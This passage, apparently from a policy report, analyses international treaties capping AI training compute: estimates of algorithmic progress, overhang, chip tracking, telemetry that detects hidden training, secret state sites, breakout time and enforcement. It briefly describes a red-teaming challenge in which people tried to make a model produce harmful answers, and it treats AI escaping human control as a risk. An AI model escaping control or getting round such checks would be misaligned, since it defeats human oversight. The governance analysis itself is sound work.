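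The 6× figure comes from a 2025 study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of text prediction. It assumes that a model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of its training compute. The researchers estimated the slope from 12 of Meta's Llama models and attributed the rest of each model's score to its methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of 2× to 50× across model families. Two other ways of analysing the data gave 10× and 20×.

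MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, produced the two highest figures. Scher used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of several score levels, he tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell. The median across the levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60×.

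The results for single levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method is unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. He expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

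The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, and their data end before reasoning models appeared. Scher's figures include the benefits of post-training but mostly leave out the compute used for it. He also tested reasoning models at their highest setting, where they use more inference to make up for less training. Developers may have prepared recent models for the tests in his index, which would exaggerate the models' progress.

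Distillation accounts for some of the rest. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to match an existing model, whose outputs can be used to train newer ones. The Rosetta Stone study tried to exclude distilled models to isolate the effect of better methods.

If a treaty left old models in use, the catch-up rate would be the relevant measure at first, because a developer under the ceiling could learn from Grok 4 or GPT-6 Astra while trying to match them. After matching them, the developer would have no better model to copy, so the higher catch-up rate would probably no longer apply. The formula uses one rate throughout, so it probably underestimates the time needed to reach a new and dangerous capability, at least if that rate comes from catch-up data.

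All of these studies also rely on thin data. Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make their growth rate as much as nine times too high. The Epoch AI post, whose author worked on some of the estimates, offers a guess that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the formula implies that a permitted run would match Grok 4 after 2.7 years, with a range from 1.6 to 9 years.

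Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much AI could improve under a compute ceiling. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020, but did much better on a general-knowledge exam. Epoch AI calculates that methods improved by 2× to 5× a year between the two. However, OpenAI was not under a ceiling in those years and could develop its methods on much larger training runs.

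### Whether a limit would slow the improvement of methods

The formula assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate after a treaty took effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed recent improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced.

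At this small scale, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient in total. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to 76 times. Ho and colleagues' results imply that training became about 22,000 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Epoch AI, it was about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²² FLOP, roughly the size of a notable training run in 2023, it would be about 350×. Developers gained another 3.7× by balancing model size and data as the Chinchilla researchers had recommended, which also helps more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

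If this reconstruction is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas came from just two, whose benefit grew as training runs got larger. A run limit would stop that growth. Everything else in the reconstruction improved efficiency by only 2.6× in 11 years, or 9% a year. At that rate, it would take about 70 years before a permitted run could match Grok 4. This is an extreme case, because it leaves out better data, post-training and any future idea as important as the Transformer.

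The evidence for scale dependence is also shaky. The LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate across five powers of ten. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is also nearly 80 times the scale at which they estimate the Transformer's advantage to be 350×, so some ideas that depend on scale could still produce large gains well below that limit.

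Better data may explain more of the progress than better networks do. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues this, though it reports signs that new methods have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, tested the two separately. It compared web pages that Reddit users had recommended in 2019 with a 2025 collection from the whole internet, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model. It also compared GPT-2 with a recent open model, OLMo-2. The change in data made the larger difference, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

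A limit on training runs would do little to stop progress that comes from better data. Developers can filter text on ordinary computers and use existing models to write new training data. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently risen without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Many new methods need little compute to invent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half came from work with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. That is a tenth of the amount for which the draft treaty would require approval.

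Finding out which inventions are worth using takes more computing power than coming up with them. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also look bad in small runs but work in large ones, so a researcher limited to small runs might discard it.

A limit would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. Matching the old models should be easier than going far beyond them, because better data and distillation work at small scale. Going far beyond them probably depends more on large experiments, so the limit may delay a new and dangerous capability for longer than the table suggests.

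### How the effect differs between the limits

Under a run limit, researchers could not test whether an idea works above the limit, or benefit from an idea that works only above it. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute scaling could substantially slow progress for this reason.

A site limit would hinder research less than a run limit, since a developer could still test an idea at large scale by linking sites or waiting longer, but it would weaken at the same rate. Today, an isolated site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 19 months to repeat Grok 4's training run. If methods improved threefold a year, the same site would need about six months to train an equally good model a year from now, and two months the year after.

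A stock limit would ration experiments, which already use a large share of the leading companies' chips, but developers could still test an idea at the largest scale by taking chips from other uses. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, offers a way to estimate how much the limit would slow AI progress. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Once developers had no more chips to reallocate, it would grow only threefold a year, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about two and a half years. Any limit on hardware would slow progress less if methods improved faster. If they improve 16-fold a year, a year's worth of progress would take only 19 months under the limit.

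### Lowering the limit over time

Negotiators could respond by lowering the ceiling every year as fast as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. After a little over four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires no approval. If methods improve 16-fold a year, the ceiling would reach that level in 20 months.

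The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after 6.3 years a cluster of that size would need one year to train a model that matched Grok 4. To prevent this, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years, and in less than three years even a single H100 would need monitoring.

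Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this path. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of these machines, and they think trying would be wrong. *The Closing Window* likewise concludes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Nobody could set the schedule with much confidence either. A ceiling cut to a third of its level each year would be too lenient if methods improved tenfold a year, and officials might find out only when a permitted model did unexpectedly well. A schedule based on the highest estimates of progress would quickly prohibit harmless scientific and commercial models. Lowering the ceiling could keep the limit effective for a few more years, but not for decades unless progress also slowed.

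### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore slow the research itself. Their draft restricts research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make violations harder to detect, such as better methods for training across many small clusters. Inspectors would monitor some of this research, and states would have to ban the rest. Scher and colleagues hope the rules will have negligible effects on other fields, even if they have to be fairly broad within AI.

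Steady progress in algorithms could weaken the ceiling gradually, but a sudden breakthrough could undermine it with little warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might also need so little compute that the ceiling would never restrain it.

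The ban would probably discourage most researchers even without perfect enforcement, because companies would stop paying for illegal work. Scher informally guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even 10% would turn the 5.7 years in the table into 57. But the remaining researchers might concentrate on the most promising ideas, and a single breakthrough could shorten the calculated delay by decades.

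### Verifying the research restrictions

Scher lists 28 measures that could help states check compliance, some of which are meant to uncover secret projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as does the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. They could also offer asylum to whistleblowers' families. Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical facilities, or search buildings and computers with an international warrant.

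Known AI companies would face closer supervision. Auditors could work there full-time, as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. To protect trade secrets, an AI program could read each company's code and alert people only when it found signs of prohibited work. Researchers might have to register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing.

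If officials checked training code against the draft treaty's list of approved methods, a hidden group could still invent a new method on its own chips, but it could not use that method in a large declared data centre without exposing it. Officials might also test new models. If a model performed better than its compute and approved methods could explain, they would have reason to suspect that someone had broken the rules.

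The number of people to watch depends on whom the rules cover. Scher estimates that the leading AI companies have thousands of technical staff, while including all software engineers and chip company employees would bring the number to tens of millions. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. A programme of interviews could cover that many people, but researchers might move to a country that refused to cooperate.

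Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and a cluster of that size is enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. If AI models learn to do research on their own, a secret project would also need far fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify such restrictions.

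### Objections to restricting research

These measures would greatly reduce scientific freedom. Computer scientists often share unfinished code, and many would have to stop. Scher warns that governments could misuse the measures for political repression, excessive surveillance and suppressing legitimate research. This risk is greatest for the most revealing measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers.

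Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, where American law classifies design information from the moment someone creates it. But a nuclear weapon design has few peaceful uses, while a better way to train neural networks could help with both medical images and chatbots. Even well-meaning officials would struggle to predict what a piece of research will lead to.

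Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit, so the scale of the damage is hard to judge. One rule he mentions would limit code to 5% of a model's training data, so that the model could not do AI research. The rule would also make new models less useful to programmers who don't work on AI.

The restrictions would probably work well against large companies, which have a lot to lose and many employees who could report violations. They would work much less well against a small group that needs only a few chips, or a government that runs a secret laboratory. Rival governments would worry most about each other's secret laboratories, so evidence from known companies might not be enough to keep those governments in the treaty.

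### The overhang argument

If chips and methods keep improving while a treaty limits training, developers could use all the improvements at once when the treaty ends. This accumulated potential is called an overhang. The fear is that a limit would replace several years of gradual progress with a sudden jump, leaving society less time to adapt and safety researchers less time to find problems in each new generation of models.

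Suppose a run limit lasts five years, while the world's computing power doubles every six months, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. By the end, the world would have 1,024 times as much computing power, and methods would be 243 times as efficient. A developer with the same share of the world's chips could then train a model with about 250,000 times the effective compute of the last frontier model before the limit. Five years of uninterrupted growth at the same rates would have reached the same level. In this worst case, the treaty would have delayed the capability without making its arrival more gradual.

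A stock limit would leave no unused chips. If it applied alone, developers would keep training models and adopt new methods as they appeared, so they would have no backlog of untried methods. When it ended, factories would have to make more chips before training runs could grow much. If a treaty combined a stock limit with a run limit, the jump at the end would come only from methods, and would be 243-fold in the example. Research restrictions could shrink it further. If they held progress to 10% a year, the jump after five years would be only 61%.

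| Five-year limit | Growth in chips | Unused improvement in methods | Possible jump in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run limit only | 1,024× | 243× | About 250,000× |
| Stock limit only | None | Little, because developers use it as it arrives | Little |
| Run and stock limits | None | 243× | 243× |
| Run and stock limits with research restrictions | None | 1.6× | 1.6× |

No government has ever capped AI training and then lifted the cap, so the historical evidence is indirect. For example, AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, combined chips and ideas that had accumulated separately. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Its creators trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, and the type of network dated from the 1980s. But they also used a newer, large collection of labelled photographs, so the improvement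 did not come from the chips and the older network design alone.

Epoch AI notes that training a language model on human feedback, or to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of effort with a model as small as GPT-2. Both became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ideas that seem useless under a low compute limit might become valuable as soon as the limit rises.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons until Japan let it lapse at the end of 1936. Less than a year later, Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons that it had been designing while the treaty was still in force. The ship did not enter service until December 1941. The end of a limit on hardware stocks would be similar, because a country might have its plans ready but would still have to build the hardware, whereas after a limit on training runs the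 hardware would already exist.

Supporters of a limit can reply that the worst case assumes the treaty has no effect on investment. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, although demand for inference would still be strong. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, and developers who had not done a large training run for five years would need time to make new methods work at scale. Even a sudden jump might be safer than no delay if researchers had used the five years to learn how to control advanced AI.

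Governments could also raise the ceiling in steps. In the example, a developer with Grok 4's share of the world's chips could do a training run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of the five years. If governments raised the ceiling tenfold each year from 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take nearly six more years to reach that level. Raising it gradually depends on the treaty ending by agreement. If the treaty collapsed in a crisis, every country would have a reason to use all its chips immediately.

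Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use. They acknowledge that a state that abandoned the agreement might then be able to build superintelligence quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using current AI. They would rely on inspections and enforcement to stop any state that tried to build superintelligence.

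### Conditions for lifting a limit

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They think five years might reduce the risk a great deal but might not be enough. Governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had been solving problems for years and agreed on how to keep superintelligence under control. Other possible conditions are strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI. Governments could also add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

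These conditions describe a safer world, but they don't specify who would decide that it had arrived or what evidence would be enough. Finke found in July 2026 that how to end a limit had received little attention. None of the earlier treaties he looked at, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Most only have rules for a country that wants to leave.

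Finke judges possible conditions by whether they reflect the real danger, whether countries could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
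| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety is the condition for relaxing the limit that best tracks the danger, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people with a strong incentive tried to make an AI model produce harmful answers. After 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

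A panel of experts could decide when to end the limit, but governments might not accept its judgement, particularly if it gave less weight to unemployment than they did. If the decision depended on a written test, companies would have a strong reason to satisfy it without becoming safer. If it depended on the absence of incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident.

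Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to work out the conditions while the limit is in force. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the member states could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He borrows this approach from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before agreeing on specific measures.

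Five years is a risky length for a fixed ceiling. If training efficiency tripled each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would still be just low enough to keep new models below Grok 4 when the agreement came up for renewal. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, new models could reach Grok 4's level a year and a half before then. A known end date would also give companies a reason to stockpile chips and prepare large training runs, as Finke points out. A country that wanted the limit to end could refuse to extend it.

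Under Finke's plan, a country could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, and he would omit the clause if no such country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Similar clauses have caused disputes. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

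Some proposals have no exit because their supporters believe that people should never build certain kinds of AI. Finke gives Anthony Aguirre as an example. International law allows a treaty without an end date, and its members could end it by unanimous consent. But any one country could then keep the limit in force after the danger had passed and deprive everyone of the benefits of advanced AI. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to join, or might break the treaty later because they had no legal way out.

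## Checking compliance, and countries that stay outside

Rival governments would accept a limit on computing power only if each could check that the others were complying. Inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, gather them in declared sites, track new chips, check what all of them were computing, and search for undeclared sites. Governments already have most of the tools to track new chips and find large data centres. Methods for checking what a chip computes are less mature, and nobody has shown a reliable way to find small hidden clusters.

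### Finding and gathering existing chips

Checking compliance would begin with a register of computing clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each country 120 days to submit one to the treaty's agency, covering all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and the country updates it every 90 days. To find owners who do not report their chips, national authorities could compare the register with sales records, interview data centre technicians and have police search for missing chips. Most governments already have these powers.

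Sales records show more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. A government that could demand this information should do much better.

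*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size in 29 to 46 days. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, so a million is only a rough upper bound on the largest cluster someone could be hiding.

Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because smugglers avoid creating the records used to track chips. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one cluster, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in 41 days. With 10,000, the same run would take 19 months. The estimate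 is therefore too uncertain for negotiators to judge how serious the problem is.

Owners would then have to open their sites to inspection or move their chips to a declared site. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every declared site from an international airport within 12 hours. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, since an owner could otherwise report chips as scrapped and keep them. Finding the largest data centres might take days or weeks. Moving the remaining chips could take much longer, because the declared sites might need new buildings.

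Gathering the chips would be unnecessary if each chip could reliably report where it was and what it was doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing such chips, with enough security for rival states to rely on them, would take two to five years. Replacing the world's chips with secure ones might take another four years, though the researchers hope engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years.

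### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors there could record each chip and follow it through packaging, testing, assembly and installation at a declared site. Under the draft treaty, an owner must give 14 days' notice and wait for the agency's approval before moving chips later.

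Serial numbers, customs papers and inspectors would be enough to start checking compliance. *The Closing Window* also proposes requiring the next generation of chips to prove their location to work. It suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, since they could rent computing power from cloud companies instead. This would keep chips in a few large data centres but make small companies more dependent on big ones.

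*How to Catch a GPU* finds no cluster size below which this kind of tracking suddenly fails. A thief needs to divert fewer chips to break a low limit than a high one, but inspectors track every chip under either limit.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors at a declared site would need to know whether the chips were training a model or only running one (inference). Training and inference leave different physical traces because training takes about three times as much computation per token and needs much more communication between chips.

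*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a program could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data transfer. The program collected these readings once a second. They reveal nothing directly about a model's weights or training data, which makes them easier for companies to accept.

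The researchers, one of whom works at MIRI, recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, using machines with up to eight chips each. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers disguised what the chips were doing.

The program was right 98.2% of the time on new runs. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else. At that rate, a thousand 30-second recordings of other activity would produce about 30 false alarms, so inspectors would need a second method to check them.

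The program also detected an average of 95.2% of training disguised in ways that were new to it. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the designers of a new disguise had studied the program's inner workings. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%.

These are good results for such a cheap method, but the tests used eight chips, and a frontier training run uses 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the chips' owner cannot falsify the readings. Preventing that would require new security features. Their program detects only whether a chip is training, so under a treaty that permits small training runs, inspectors would also need to add up the FLOP.

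More detailed measurements can be impractical. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a 2026 system that identified different kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy. Its measuring tool made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, so inspectors could use it for occasional checks at most.

Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare each job, and then the inspectors could rerun a small part of it on other computers. If the results matched, the declaration would probably be true. Inspectors would need access to the owner's code and data. Scher describes research on checking chip use as early-stage, but cameras and resident inspectors are available now. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

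Since any of these methods could fail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification. The layers combine security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices, and information from people such as inspectors and whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat all of them. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, together they would detect it 87.5% of the time. In practice the methods might fail together, particularly if one government controlled the building, its power supply and its staff.

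### Limits built into the chips

Chips could also be built to enforce a limit. Aguirre's proposal includes chips that need regular permission from a regulator and connect only to approved partners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds a tamper-proof ceiling on the number of operations and a lock on which models a chip can run. The paper acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use, especially those that require hardware changes.

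The main difficulty is security, because a treaty would have to protect AI chips from their owner, which might be a government, rather than from thieves, as a phone maker does. Scher thinks current chips are not secure enough for this. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments fund research now to turn the prototypes into mechanisms that can withstand an attack by a state.

Until then, if inspectors cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Inspectors can do this reliably by watching the power supply that the chips in a declared site share. But switching the chips off would also stop all their permitted uses, so an unprepared world might have to choose between accepting a limit it could not verify and losing much of its AI.

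### Searching for undeclared sites

All these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. How easily they could find other chips depends mainly on the size of the site. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 to 15 MW and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres.

*How to Catch a GPU* describes a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. This is the only study supporting the paper's estimate that detection works well down to about 10,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

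Smaller sites also resemble far more other facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough power to run about 100 H100-equivalents. Electricity records would not narrow the search much, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much power.

The next table shows how many H100-equivalents a cheater would need to reach various ceilings within a year, again assuming 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip.

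| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Power | Prospect of finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 32–48 kW | Very poor |
| 10²⁵ | 320 | 0.3–0.5 MW | Poor |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 3–5 MW | Uncertain |
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 32–48 MW | Good, unless a state hides it |

The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is so low that a cheater could reach it with a few racks of equipment, which would be much harder to spot than a training run on 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing their 16-chip threshold is "likely to be challenging". For a cheater to need 10,000 chips for a year, the ceiling would have to be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 300 times the draft's figure and more than half of Grok 4's training compute. A limit that satellites alone could enforce would therefore have allowed models close to the 2025 frontier.

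A low limit can be useful even if inspectors miss small violations. Someone who secretly ran 1,000 chips for a year could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 30 times the draft's ceiling but only a sixteenth of Grok 4's training compute. The low limit leaves a margin between the smallest forbidden training runs and those likely to be dangerous, and a cheater who wanted to cross that margin quickly would need a site large enough to be noticed. However, honest developers would be barred from training models that a dishonest one could train undetected, and suspicion of small violations could damage trust between governments.

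Negotiators faced a similar choice over nuclear tests. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. The cap formally took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. An AI treaty could likewise start with a limit that inspectors can check and lower it as their methods improve. But unlike the 150-kiloton cap, which always allowed explosions of the same size, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow more capable models every year.

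### Secret state projects and military sites

The estimates so far assume nobody is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined government might be able to conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Using today's methods, a secret project would need 8 to 13 years to repeat Astra's training run with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 months with 100,000.

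Under the draft treaty, a country that suspected another of a violation could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The draft requires its governing council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it, though no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The draft partly compensates for this weakness in its own rules by giving both countries all the agency's information and letting them run their own intelligence operations.

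Military data centres would be especially hard to inspect. Some have more than 16 H100-equivalents but do work unrelated to AI, and armies don't want a rival's inspectors near their computers. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. They acknowledge that other countries might see this as unfair. It would also weaken verification at the sites that rivals suspect most.

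*The Closing Window* warns that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect. A state that had not stockpiled chips would still have to convince its rivals of this. Satellite images, studies of the power supply and records of chip sales could help show that no large number of chips had gone missing, without anyone having to enter a military base.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it despite deep distrust, and it led to hundreds of inspections of nuclear forces and facilities in its first few years. However, START's inspectors mostly counted large weapons with an obvious purpose, while an inspector who finds a rack of AI chips still has to establish what it is for.

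### Breakout time

Inspections cannot physically stop a government that expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden training run. Other countries would have to notice the violation, agree on a response and carry it out before the government could build the prohibited system, a period called the breakout time.

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, 2.5 to 4 times the estimate for Astra. A state's breakout time would then depend on what it had when it left the treaty.

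| What the state has when it leaves | Time to reach 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|
| A million H100-equivalents | 4 months |
| Factories that make 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, but no chips yet | 15 months |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents and no factories | 3 years |
| Neither chips nor factories | A decade or more |

The last row is Scher and colleagues' estimate, and the others use the standard chip speed. The factory row assumes that every chip joins the training run as soon as it is made, and it uses a production rate at the upper end of the estimates for Huawei in 2026.

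Leaving chips in place reduces breakout time from years to months, and better training methods would reduce it further. If a state had secretly made training three times as efficient, a million chips would need 39 days instead of four months.

Governments could lengthen breakout time without destroying the chips by capping production, or by slowing the connections between chips so that a state would have to rewire its data centres before training. Scher and colleagues also mention a remote switch that would let the governing council turn off chips whose use it could not verify. But the council decides by consensus, so the switch would not work against the United States or China unless the treaty let one of them turn off the other's chips, which neither would readily accept. Hackers might also find a way to use the switch.

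The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium to lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. The negotiators knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI system needs. The agreement also illustrates a political risk, because the United States abandoned it in 2018.

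### Countries that refuse to take part

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the United States and China agree. The draft treaty gives them a reason to join, because members could normally buy AI chips and use them under inspection, while the agency would normally refuse sales to non-members. Even sales of chipmaking machines between members would need the council's consensus, since a country might otherwise join, build factories and then leave.

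If this were not enough, members could stop renting computing power to customers in countries outside the treaty. They could also impose economic sanctions and deny visas. How well these measures worked would depend on which country had refused to join.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped advancing their AI but did nothing about other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Restricting chip exports would work best against a smaller country that depends on imports, because its existing chips would wear out and it would have to rely on smuggling. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because of its disputed status. It is not a member of the IAEA but accepts the agency's inspections through an agreement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for AI.

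China would be much harder to stop, because it makes its own chips. Huawei may produce 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents in a year, and with those chips alone China could reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 15 months to two years. Export controls would make this slower and more expensive, but the United States would be unlikely to keep a strict limit on its own companies in the meantime.

If the United States refused to join, other countries could withhold Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. But the countries that make them have close ties with the United States, and some rely on it for their defence. A complete cut-off would also come too late, because the 3 million H100-equivalents that Google already has could alone perform 10²⁸ operations in 39 days.

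Some supporters would use force as a last resort. *The Closing Window* says that countries might have to disrupt AI development by military means in extreme cases, and Scher's enforcement options include destroying infrastructure. The threat is meant to deter governments so that nobody has to carry it out. Scher believes that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, which would give every country a strong reason to prevent it. He also argues that cheating on an AI treaty is less attractive than cheating on a nuclear weapons treaty, because a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them too.

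*The Closing Window* accepts that leaders might be unwilling to act, but expects that anyone worried enough to halt their own country's AI development would also be worried enough to enforce the halt elsewhere. But a government that refuses to join probably does not share that worry. It would see an attack on its data centres to enforce the halt as aggression, and if it had nuclear weapons, the attack could lead to the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent. The United Nations Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

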